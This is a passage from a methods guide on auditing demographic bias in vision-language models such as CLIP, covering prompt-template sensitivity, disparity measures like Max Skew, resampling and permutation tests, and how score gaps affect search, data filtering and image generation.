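| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.00 | 26 |
| BLIP-2 | 99.75 | 47 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 100.00 | 12 |

Many of these reversals may involve gaps close to zero. Even so, BLIP-2 and Phi-4-multimodal have almost the same bias score, but changing the wording seems to reverse the gender gap for nearly half the traits in one model and an eighth in the other.

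### Tests that found more stable results

Some other tests found less sensitivity to wording. *VIGNETTE* (2025) tried two paraphrases of each of its main prompts on Llama 3.2, and the answers matched fully or partially far more often than they differed completely. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the race and gender of faces in photographs and asked models to choose between two versions. They report stable results when they reworded the prompts, but the direction of the bias changed when they changed the question. Models tended to choose the man when asked who earned more and the woman when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

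*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested four rewordings on two recent commercial models that rated places, for example by how intelligent their residents are. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality under every version except one with a reversed scale. Rewording mostly affected how often the model refused. When the prompt gave places as coordinates, the model refused to rate intelligence 10 percent of the time with the original template and 61 percent with the reversed scale. An audit of a generative model should therefore report refusals for each wording as well as for each group.

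### Testing a family of templates

The auditor should fix a family of templates before looking at any results, including the template that the product uses and several others with the same meaning. Other people should check that the meanings match, as Seshadri and colleagues' reviewers did. "Does the person look annoying?" asks about appearance and "Is the person annoying?" about character, so a difference between their results is not necessarily instability. The class names should stay the same across templates, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the template or the class name caused a change.

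Choosing prompt templates after seeing the results can make bias measures appear to agree. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared three bias measures for language models and found that the measures agreed poorly. They then paraphrased the prompts, tried many combinations and kept those that produced the most agreement. The correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.18 to 0.98 for religion. Because they chose the prompts for agreement, these higher correlations are weak evidence that the measures capture the same bias.

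The auditor then calculates the gap for each template. The next table gives invented mean class probabilities of "criminal" for two groups.

| Template | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a ... | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.08 |
| a picture of a ... | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| a portrait of a ... | 0.27 | 0.23 | +0.04 |
| a close-up photo of a ... | 0.35 | 0.23 | +0.12 |
| the face of a ... | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
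| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

Replacing "photo" with "picture" raises both groups' means by 0.10 and does not change the gap. Replacing "a photo of a" with "the face of a" lowers the mean by 0.12 in group A and raises it by 0.02 in group B, so the gap moves by 0.14 and changes sign. An auditor who used only one template could have reported a gap anywhere from +0.12 to −0.06, depending on the template. The gap was positive under four templates and negative under one, with an average of +0.05.

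If the groups are small, the sign change could be due to chance. To test this, the auditor calculates how much each photograph's probability changes between the two templates and compares the average change in group A with that in group B. GRAS lacks this test. The count of signs is only descriptive, because if every template were equally likely to favour either group, at least four of five would still favour the same group three times in eight. That figure also assumes the templates are independent, which they are not when run on the same photographs.

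### Averaging over templates

Many studies report only an average over templates. Berg and colleagues average their bias scores this way, and *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages its results over six templates. An average depends less on one odd wording, but it may not describe any of the templates well. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested two kinds of template on the language model BERT-large. For the trait "empathy", the bias score was 2.49 with one kind, 0.07 with the other, and 0.99 when the two were pooled.

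Averaging the text embeddings hides more, because it happens before the softmax. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the vector for class k is

ū_k = (1/M) Σ_m u_k,m

where u_k,m is the embedding of class k in template m and M is the number of templates. Multiplying a photograph's embedding by ū_k gives the average of its M cosines. (Developers often rescale ū_k to length one, which changes the numbers somewhat.) The result is a single classifier with a single gap, so the spread between templates disappears.

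The single gap can also differ greatly from the gaps it combines. In the next table, everyone in a group has the same log-odds of "criminal" against "human being". The last column averages the log-odds before converting them to probabilities.

| Log-odds in group A | Log-odds in group B | Gap, template 1 | Gap, template 2 | Gap after averaging embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | −1 and +1 | +0.46 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
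| +6 and −4 | +4 and −6 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.46 |

In the upper row, two large gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the lower row, both templates show almost no gap, because both groups have probabilities near 1 under the first template and near 0 under the second. Averaging moves the groups to the middle of the scale, where the same difference in log-odds produces a large gap in probability.

If a product classifies images with embeddings averaged across prompt templates, the auditor should use them too, since they determine what users see. The auditor should also report the gap for each template alongside that result, which takes little extra work because averaging already requires computing every template's embeddings.

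## Turning probabilities into a measure of disparity

An audit produces a probability for every class on every photograph, which the auditor has to reduce to a few numbers that compare groups. The common ways of doing this can disagree even about which group fares worse. The next table gives an invented example with three classes and two groups, each containing two kinds of photograph in equal numbers.

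| Photographs | human being | suspicious person | criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Group A, second half | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Group A, mean | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Group B, first half | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Group B, second half | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Group B, mean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

### Five summaries of the same table

For "criminal", the gap in mean class probability is 0.12, meaning that the class receives 0.12 more of the total probability in group A than in group B. The ratio of the means is 2.2, so the class receives 2.2 times as much in group A, but the ratio does not show whether the amounts are large or tiny.

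Both numbers describe one class. The total variation distance covers the whole list:

TV = ½ Σ_k |m_k(A) − m_k(B)|

where m_k(A) is the mean probability of class k in group A. In the example it is ½ (0.07 + 0.05 + 0.12) = 0.12, the amount of average probability that would have to move between classes to make the groups' averages equal. It suits an auditor who wants to know whether the groups differ on any class. But it has no direction, and a shift from "human being" to "criminal" counts as much as a shift from "human being" to "person". It also misses differences that cancel within a group, which a Wasserstein distance for each class would detect.

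The gap in mean log-odds compares two classes on each photograph before averaging. The mean of log(p_criminal / p_human being) is −2.102 in group A and −1.936 in group B, a gap of about −0.17. By this measure, "criminal" is slightly less likely relative to "human being" in group A, although its mean probability there is more than twice as high. This happens because the odds of "criminal" against "human being" are only 1 to 96 in the first half of group A. Raising the probability of "criminal" from 0.01 to 0.02 on those photographs, and lowering that of "human being" by the same amount, would change the gap in log-odds to +0.19 but raise the gap in mean class probability only from 0.120 to 0.125. The gap in mean log-odds shows how the balance between two descriptions differs between groups, but doesn't show how much probability either description receives.

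Papers on removing bias often report the gap in top-1 rate averaged over classes:

(1/K) Σ_k |r_k(A) − r_k(B)|

where r_k is the top-1 rate of class k and K is the number of classes. "Criminal" is the top label for half of group A and nobody in group B, so the three gaps are 50, 0 and 50 percentage points, and the average is 33. This describes how differently the model hands out labels, but its size depends on the length of the list. The top-1 rates in each group add up to one, so the absolute gaps can't add up to more than 2, and their average can't exceed 2/K. Adding 49 classes that never win would reduce the 33 points to 1.9 without changing anybody's label. Taking half the sum instead, which is the total variation distance between the two sets of labels, gives 50 points with either list.

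Some published debiasing results exceed this upper limit. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, print the averaged formula for a test with 52 occupations, and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses it too. With 52 classes the result can't be above 3.8 points, but the second paper reports values from 9.55 to 11.72. Jung and colleagues describe the measure as a gap in recall. Recall for carpenters is the share of real carpenters whom the model labels "carpenter". An average recall gap can be as large as 100 points, so the published numbers are probably recall gaps and not the parity gaps that the formula describes. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the photographs are carpenters, a model that labels everyone correctly will still have a parity gap, but it will have no recall gap.

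### Ratios near zero

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *A Comprehensive Social Bias Audit of Contrastive Vision–Language Models*, use a ratio called Max Skew. For two groups with top-1 rates p_A and p_B it is

max(|p_A − p_B| / p_B, |p_B − p_A| / p_A)

which equals the higher rate divided by the lower one, minus one. Rates of 1 and 5 percent give a Max Skew of 4, while rates of 41 and 45 percent give 0.1. The gap is four points in both cases, and far more people receive the label in the second.

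The score also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 1 percent of one group and 5 percent of another receive the label "criminal", the Max Skew is 4 for receiving the label but 0.04 for *not* receiving it, because the rates are then 99 and 95 percent. The score is unstable when rates are low. With 100 photographs in each group, one more "criminal" label in the first group would lower the score from 4 to 1.5, and one fewer would make it infinite.

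With more than two groups, Max Skew is averaged over all pairs, and one group with a rate near zero can dominate the average. In OpenAI's FairFace audit, the rate of crime-related labels ranged from 1.3 percent for East Asian people to 24.9 percent for White people. The average Max Skew across all seven groups is 4.5, but it would be 1.5 without the East Asian group. Max Skew is undefined for the non-human labels because the East Asian rate was 0.0 percent.

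Another drawback of ratios of mean class probabilities is that they depend heavily on the logit scale. Suppose the cosine for "criminal" is 0.03 below the cosine for "human being" in one group and 0.05 below it in another. At a scale of 100, the probabilities of "criminal" are 0.047 and 0.007, a ratio of 7. At a scale of 200, the ratio is 54, even though the difference between the probabilities falls from 0.041 to 0.002.

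Max Skew differs from Berg and colleagues' MaxSkew for search results and from the similar "Skew" that Jung and colleagues use. When the reference share is one half for each gender, the two search measures can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but Max Skew has no upper limit.

### Max Skew in six models

Al Sahili and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of model size, training set size and data source. They compared two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP with the same two sizes of OpenCLIP, each size trained once on LAION-400M and once on LAION-2B. They tested the models on 10,954 portraits from FairFace and 4,934 from PATA, another set of faces labelled by gender and ethnicity. The table shows the Max Skew of crime labels by gender and by race, and the percentage of all portraits that received a crime label.

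| Model | FairFace: gender | race | crime labels | PATA: gender | race | crime labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% | 1.09 | 3.59 | 3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% | 0.20 | 1.54 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% | 1.86 | 0.69 | 8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.30 | 5% | 1.98 | 1.34 | 7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% | 3.10 | 2.18 | 8% |
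| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% | 1.24 | 4.64 | 7% |

The paper describes sentences about criminals and animals, but almost no portrait received an animal label and at most 13 percent received a crime label. The class set must therefore have included harmless classes, which the paper doesn't list.

On FairFace, the two models with the highest gender skew assign crime labels least often. If the portraits are half men and half women, a skew of 2.65 and an overall rate of 3 percent imply rates of about 1.3 and 4.7 percent for the two genders, a gap of 3.4 points. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has less than half that skew, but its rates are about 5 and 11 percent, a gap of 6 points. Ranking the models by the gap in percentage points would reverse their order.

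Several of the paper's conclusions don't match its own table. For crime labels, race skew is at least twice gender skew in only five of the twelve cases and is lower than gender skew in three, although the text says it is consistently at least twice as high. According to the text, every measure of bias in OpenCLIP got worse with more LAION data, but the larger model's gender skew on PATA fell from 3.10 to 1.24. The conclusion says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew, but for the larger model on FairFace, gender skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18 and race skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. The text also gives the larger LAION-2B model the highest rate of crime labels, but its rate on FairFace is 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14. In a separate table of differences between small and large models, the row for the LAION-2B models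 contains the LAION-400M figures. The safest reading is that size and training data both affected the skew, in directions that varied with the probe images and the model.

One of the debiasing methods that Al Sahili and colleagues tested shows how a ratio can mislead. Bias Prompts removes directions linked to gender or race from the text embeddings. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, it cut the gender skew of crime labels on FairFace from 1.19 to 0.11, but the share of portraits with a crime label rose from 8 to 28 percent. With equal numbers of men and women, the rates for the two sexes would have risen from about 5 and 11 percent to 26.5 and 29.5 percent. The model treated men and women more equally by giving crime labels to many more of both. The same method reduced the skew of a small OpenCLIP model on PATA from 1.98 to 0.07, while the share of crime labels rose from 7 to 19 percent. The researchers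 sensibly recommend tracking the rates of harmful labels alongside the skew.

### Resampling people

A bootstrap estimates how much a gap would vary across different samples of people. The auditor draws photographs at random from each group, with replacement, until each new sample is as large as the original group, and then recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the range spanned by the middle 95 percent of the results is a 95 percent confidence interval. This works even for measures whose standard error has no simple formula.

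If some people appear more than once, the auditor should draw people and keep all of each person's photographs together. Suppose there are 100 people with five photographs each, and 80 percent of the variance in the probability of "criminal" is between people. The 500 photographs then carry about as much information as 119 photographs of different people, and drawing them separately would make the interval far too narrow. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), a paper on language models, applies this principle to 400 test questions, each presented with its answers in three different orders. Keeping the three versions of each question together changed the intervals, but none of the main comparisons changed sign.

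The same problem arises with edited photographs. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 480 images, which show 48 combinations of occupation and person in ten versions each, one for every pairing of five races and two genders. They resample the original people as well as the individual test items.

When an auditor compares two methods on the same photographs, they should recalculate the difference between the methods in every bootstrap sample. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* reports an average gap of 9.55 for the new method and 9.63 for the older one, with bootstrap standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.86. The new method's advantage is about a tenth of either standard deviation. An interval for the difference could be narrower than those standard deviations suggest, since an unusual sample of photographs may affect both methods alike, but the paper doesn't give one.

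### Shuffling group labels

To test whether a gap could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the photographs, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the groups also differ in another respect, such as the proportion of women, the auditor can shuffle race labels separately among women and among men.

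With very small groups, one can list every shuffle. In an earlier example, four people had probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 for "criminal", and four others had 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.00. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a gap of 0.35, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. The gap in top-1 rate is zero in all 70, because nobody has "criminal" as the top label.

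Shuffling is especially important for measures that ignore the sign of a gap, such as total variation distance and Max Skew. These are almost always above zero, even when the groups don't really differ. For example, if two groups of 50 photographs have the same true mean probability of "criminal", with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group, the expected absolute gap between their sample means is 0.016. A bootstrap interval for such a measure hardly ever includes zero, so it can't replace shuffling.

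In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) tested four CLIP models. They measured how much closer, in average cosine similarity, short statements about work and other activities were to 110 photographs of men than to 110 photographs of women. They computed intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the photographs, then shuffled the gender labels to estimate the average absolute difference expected by chance. The observed averages were 1.84 to 2.00 times as large as the chance averages.

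The paper treats any ratio above 1 as bias beyond chance. This is too lenient, because roughly half of all shuffles would also exceed the average shuffle. The proper test is to count how many shuffles reach the observed value, but the paper doesn't report this number.

The design is still worth copying, but the numbers are unreliable. Five of the six confidence intervals for categories of work don't contain their estimates. For technical labour, the estimate is −0.898 and the interval runs from −0.012 to 0.080. For domestic labour, the interval's lower limit is above its upper limit, and the estimate of 1.18 is far too large for a difference between average CLIP cosines. The paper also gives the number of statements as 150 in one place and 320 in another.

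### Many classes, groups and templates

With eight classes, eight combinations of race and gender and five templates, an auditor can make 8 × 28 × 5 = 1,120 comparisons, because eight groups form 28 pairs. If there were no real differences, about 56 of these would still have p-values below 0.05. (GRAS makes no correction for this.)

The total number of significant results is informative even without a correction for multiple comparisons. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares the objects that five image generators drew for nine demographic groups with a baseline. Its 360 permutation tests, with 10,000 shuffles each, produced 269 p-values below 0.01. Chance alone would produce three or four, so most of the differences must be real, though the total doesn't show which ones.

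The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 360 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00014. Since 10,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.0001, an auditor would need more shuffles. The correction is also too strict when the comparisons overlap, as they do when probabilities add up to one and templates have nearly the same meaning.

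A better method is to divide every gap in each shuffle by its standard error and keep only the largest result. An observed gap, divided by its own standard error, is significant if it exceeds 95 percent of these largest results. This accounts for the overlap, provided that each photograph keeps all its class probabilities under all templates when its group label is shuffled.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a bootstrap version of this method to calculate confidence intervals for 36 estimates at once. If the estimates were independent, each interval would have to extend 3.2 standard errors each way, instead of the usual 1.96, for a 95 percent chance that all 36 contain the true values. The intervals can be narrower when the estimates overlap.

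### Variation that resampling misses

Bootstraps and shuffles keep the audit's set-up fixed. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) varied it to see whether the results would hold. They tested how well CLIP's ViT-B/32 recognises objects in photographs of men and of women. Object labels, unlike "criminal", can be correct or incorrect for a photograph, so the researchers could measure performance by average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

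They first followed common practice, inferring gender from words such as "man" and "woman" in the annotations. With this method, they found no significant overall difference between men and women across 364 objects in the Visual Genome photographs. They then left out photographs in which the people were very small, and stopped using words like "mother", which annotators often applied to animals. For each object, they also gave both groups five photographs without the object for every one with it. After these changes, the model did significantly better on photographs of men. For some objects, including earrings and helmets, the gap changed direction.

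The last change matters because precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, depends on how common an object is. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of neckties and wrongly reports a necktie in 10 percent of the photographs without one. Its precision is 89 percent if half the photographs contain a necktie, but 47 percent if a tenth do. If neckties are more common in the photographs of men, the model will seem to work better for men even if both of its error rates are the same for everyone.

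In a second study, using household photographs from four continents, Hall and colleagues found that the measured gap for Africa depended on how they matched the dataset's labels to the model's classes. For bookcases, the evaluation method determined which of two models had the larger gap. An audit of "criminal" also involves choosing which group labels to use, which photographs to exclude and how to crop the rest. The auditor should recalculate the gap under reasonable alternatives to each choice.

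Comparisons between training methods also vary because retraining the same model can give a different gap. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the tests of FairCLIP, a method that trains CLIP to give every group a similar distribution of image-text similarities. They trained each model three times and used it to detect glaucoma in eye scans. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

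| Attribute | CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 11.8 ± 6.8 |
| Gender | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 |
| Language | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 |

The standard deviations are often larger than the differences between the methods. Even for ethnicity, where FairCLIP looks much better, the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. One lucky run could have made either method look fairer.

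FairCLIP greatly reduced the distance it trains the model to minimise. For Black patients, the distance fell from about 12,000 with ordinary fine-tuning to 31, but the gap in predictions by race did not shrink. Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code used the test data to choose the best version of each model, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new data. Their own results don't support the claim that FairCLIP improves fairness or performance.

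### A reporting checklist

A published audit should include:

- the model and checkpoint, the logit scale, every class and every template;
- the number of people and photographs in each group, and who assigned the group labels;
- the mean class probability and top-1 rate of every class in every group, side by side;
- the gap on both measures, with a confidence interval from resampling people;
- the comparison the auditor chose in advance, the number of other comparisons and the correction for them;
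- the smallest and largest gap across templates, neutral classes and other choices of set-up.

The next table gives some of the values on this list for "criminal" in the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, using the 2023 audit by Birhane and coauthors. Each gap is the value for Black men minus the value for Black women.

| | Mean class probability | Top-1 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black men (93) | 0.65 | 77.4% |
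| Black women (104) | 0.45 | 41.3% |
| Gap | +0.20 | +36 points |
| 95 percent interval | +0.06 to +0.34 at the widest | +23 to +49 points |
| Logit scale | 100 | no effect |
| Range over templates | one template tested | one template tested |
| Range over neutral classes | one neutral class tested | one neutral class tested |

The interval for the means relies on the variance bound, so a bootstrap on the full matrix would probably give a narrower one.

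## Whether a gap in probabilities matters in use

Suppose a photo app shows only the most probable label. The model gives one person's photo probabilities of 0.55 for "human being" and 0.45 for "criminal", and gives another person's photo 0.95 and 0.05. The app shows "human being" for both, so a sceptic can object that the difference harms nobody. The sceptic can also object that no real product asks a model to choose between those two labels.

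In some systems, a gap in average probabilities does not affect users. If an app sorts photographs under a fixed list of harmless occupations and discards the probabilities, the top-1 rates on that list describe what users see, and the average probability of "criminal" is irrelevant. But zero-shot classifiers are designed to let users change the list. Suppose a classifier labels two people "human being", giving the first person a probability of 0.55 for that label and 0.45 for "criminal". A user then replaces "human being" with "visitor", which has 0.7 times the weight on both photographs. The first person's label becomes "criminal", because 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 is less than 0.45, while the second person's becomes "visitor". The original probabilities showed that the first person was close to a demeaning label, even though both people had the same label.

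Many systems also use scores without ever choosing a label. A search engine ranks photographs by their cosine similarity to a query, a tagging service shows every tag above a cutoff, and a data filter keeps images that score high enough. A photo search for "criminal" doesn't include "human being" as an alternative label. It therefore makes sense to examine scores as well as labels, but the mean class probability is not necessarily the right summary of those scores.

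### Which measure fits which system

| What the system does | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| Shows the most probable label | Top-1 rate, on the product's own classes |
| Shows every tag above a fixed cutoff | Exceedance rate: the share of a group's photographs above that cutoff |
| Keeps image-caption pairs above a fixed cosine | Exceedance rate of the cosine, or pass rate |
| Returns the first k search results | A group's share of those results, compared with its share of the collection |
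| Draws a written answer at random from the model's probabilities | Mean class probability |

The exceedance rate is the height of the curve S(t) at the cutoff the system uses. In the test on members of Congress, for example, the cutoff would be 4 percent or 0.5 percent, depending on the service's setting. The mean class probability fits the system in the last row exactly if the sampling temperature is 1. For the other systems, the mean is a substitute, useful mainly when the auditor doesn't know the cutoff or the classes.

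Researchers who test debiasing methods already vary the measure by task. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) uses equality of opportunity for classification and Berg and colleagues' MaxSkew for search. MaxSkew divides each group's share of the results by its share of the collection, takes the logarithm, and keeps the largest value. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* instead takes the absolute value of each logarithm before keeping the largest. If men make up half the collection and 70 of the first 100 results, MaxSkew is log(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, but the absolute version is |log(0.30/0.50)| = 0.51. The absolute version becomes infinite if a group is missing from the results.

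Softmax probabilities can put photographs in the wrong order for a search, because each probability also depends on how well the other sentences match the same photograph, while a search ranks photographs by how well they match one sentence. The next table shows two invented photographs at a logit scale of 100.

| | Cosine with "criminal" | Cosine with "human being" | Probability of "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
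| Photograph 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

A search for "criminal" ranks photograph 1 first, although its probability of "criminal" is much lower. An auditor of a search engine therefore needs the cosines.

Comparing average cosines is not enough either, because users see only the top of the ranking. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average cosine with a query, 0.20, but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. If the cosines in each group are normally distributed, 0.13 percent of the first group and 2.3 percent of the second score above 0.26. The second group supplies about 94 percent of the results above that score.

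### Filters for training data

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines how a fixed cutoff affects different groups by applying DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web. The filter uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and keeps pairs above 0.243, which are the top 30 percent.

The pairs had no demographic labels, so the researchers estimated them for images with exactly one face. One method compared each image's CLIP embedding with those of the Chicago portraits. By this method, 608 of 2,444 images of women passed the filter (24.9 percent), compared with 847 of 3,070 images of men (27.6 percent). The gap of 2.7 points is 2.3 times its standard error. With labels from Amazon's face-analysis service, the gap was 3.8 points. This modest gap considerably enlarged an existing imbalance,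 with images of men outnumbering images of women by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent after it.

The racial pattern was less expected. Images that the CLIP-based method labelled Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. The pass rate was 35 percent for Black men and 29 percent for Black women. A high pass rate is not necessarily favourable treatment, because an image can pass with a demeaning caption if CLIP associates that caption with the picture. Hong and colleagues found that captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they also mentioned women, while captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men.

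How the researchers defined a group mattered even more. Captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time, far more often than images of women did. Language probably explains part of the difference, since English captions passed 48 percent of the time and captions in other languages passed less often. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ people passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Hong and colleagues caution that these differences may not come from CLIP's associations, because pictures of some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

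A stricter filter can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in what gets selected. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image looks. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on data selected with this model. About 1.2 billion images in the resulting dataset score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reach 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. Among images scoring above 6.5, captions mentioning women were over-represented, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented.

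To see the effect of the cutoff, suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation above another's. If a filter keeps the top 30 percent of the lower group, the higher group's pass rate is 1.12 times the lower group's. If it keeps only 1 in 2,000 of the lower group, the ratio rises to 1.42. An auditor who reported only the gap in average scores would give the same number for both filters.

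### Scores that steer image generators

Developers also use scores to choose the best of several generated images, or to adjust a generator's starting noise until the score rises. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the second method with several scoring models. After they optimised for ImageReward or HPS, two models trained on human preferences, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the images of Black people as White. With CLIP as the scorer, more than 26 percent of images labelled female changed to male. This process doesn't pick a top label, so top-1 rates would not describe it.

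One of the scorers, VQAScore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows what a given text describes. Audits of generative models use the same kind of probability. VQAScore ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. These rankings show a consistent order but not how much the scores differ.

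The rankings also come from artificial images, which may mislead. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened skin in the same picture and recorded how four scorers responded. On generated faces, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor clearly favoured darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211. On 210 real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, a slight preference for lighter skin, and the unaltered photograph generally scored best. Changing skin lightness is not the same as changing a person's apparent race, so these results don't refute Abdel Magid and colleagues' findings, but they do mean that an auditor should confirm a score gap on real photographs.

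### Whether associations predict search results

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether a measure of association predicts what a search returns. They used BLIP-2 and two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP. For one experiment, they blended pairs of Chicago portraits to make 1,000 faces for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men.

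The researchers scored each face by taking its average cosine with the 25 most positive words in a rated vocabulary, subtracting its average cosine with the 25 most negative, and dividing by the standard deviation. They put each word in a neutral sentence, such as "This is the word happy". For each face, the model then retrieved the 500 closest sentences out of 20,000, and the researchers averaged human ratings of how positive the retrieved words were. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the score and the average rating over the 1,000 faces in a group, which is 1 if both put the faces in the same order.

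The average correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Forty-two of the analyses were baselines, such as testing whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 combined social groups with positive or negative content.

| Query | Items retrieved | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Positive and negative words | 0.81 |
| Names of groups | Positive and negative pictures | 0.78 |
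| Positive and negative pictures | Names of groups | 0.91 |
| Positive and negative words | Faces | 0.78 |

The lowest values that the researchers discuss come from BLIP-2 in the second row, 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men.

High correlations are unsurprising because both numbers come from the same cosines. A face close to the most negative words will usually be close to other negative words too. The study is therefore good evidence that an association measure predicts search results when nobody retrains the model. It is weaker evidence about gaps between groups, because each correlation compares items within one group. If every search with a Black woman's face returned words that were more negative by the same amount, the correlation for Black women would not change. Ghate and colleagues did find that the faces and names of Black women had the most negative associations on average,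 but that result does not describe the retrieved items.

The link between a CLIP model's bias and bias in use may disappear when developers build CLIP into a larger model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They trained only the connecting layers, then measured the combined systems' bias in answering questions and writing captions. None of the 28 correlations between a CLIP model's bias and the combined system's bias was significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06.

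With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But Ramos and colleagues also plausibly suggest that the original differences mattered little because training made the models' representations more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994. An auditor should test the finished system instead of assuming that it has its image encoder's biases.

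Research on language models has produced a similar dispute. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model can hold a social association without using it to answer, especially when stronger evidence is available. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same bias measures before and after adapting models through prompts, and found that biases do carry over. It suggests that earlier studies may have missed this connection because they measured bias differently at the two stages. For an image system, the equivalent would be to compare, for example, pass rates at the same cutoff before and after a change to the model.

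### From captions to model bias

If gaps in association were mostly artefacts of the test, they should have little relation to the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues examined this relation for gender. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of about 200 million people in the dataset's images. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in their caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

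They compared this share with the word's gender bias in CLIP:

d(c) = (mean cosine with images of women − mean cosine with images of men) / standard deviation

This is a soft measure that uses neither a softmax nor a top label. A straight line explained 57, 64 or 71 percent of the measure's variation across words, depending on the probe images, and the highest figure was for images from LAION-400M itself.

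The researchers repeated the comparison with two versions of Stable Diffusion, measuring the share of women among 100 generated images per word. The line explained 64 percent of the variance for one version and 63 percent for the other. This matters for the sceptic's objection because users see those images. The same training-data statistic predicts the gap in cosines and the share of women in the images about equally well. But the evidence is indirect because the study did not report how well CLIP's gaps predict the gaps in Stable Diffusion's images.

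The paper summarises the result as predicting 60–70 percent of gender bias. That percentage describes variation between words, not the size or cause of the bias. If CLIP placed every word closer to men by the same extra amount, the percentage would stay the same. To show cause, researchers would have to change the captions or images and retrain the model.

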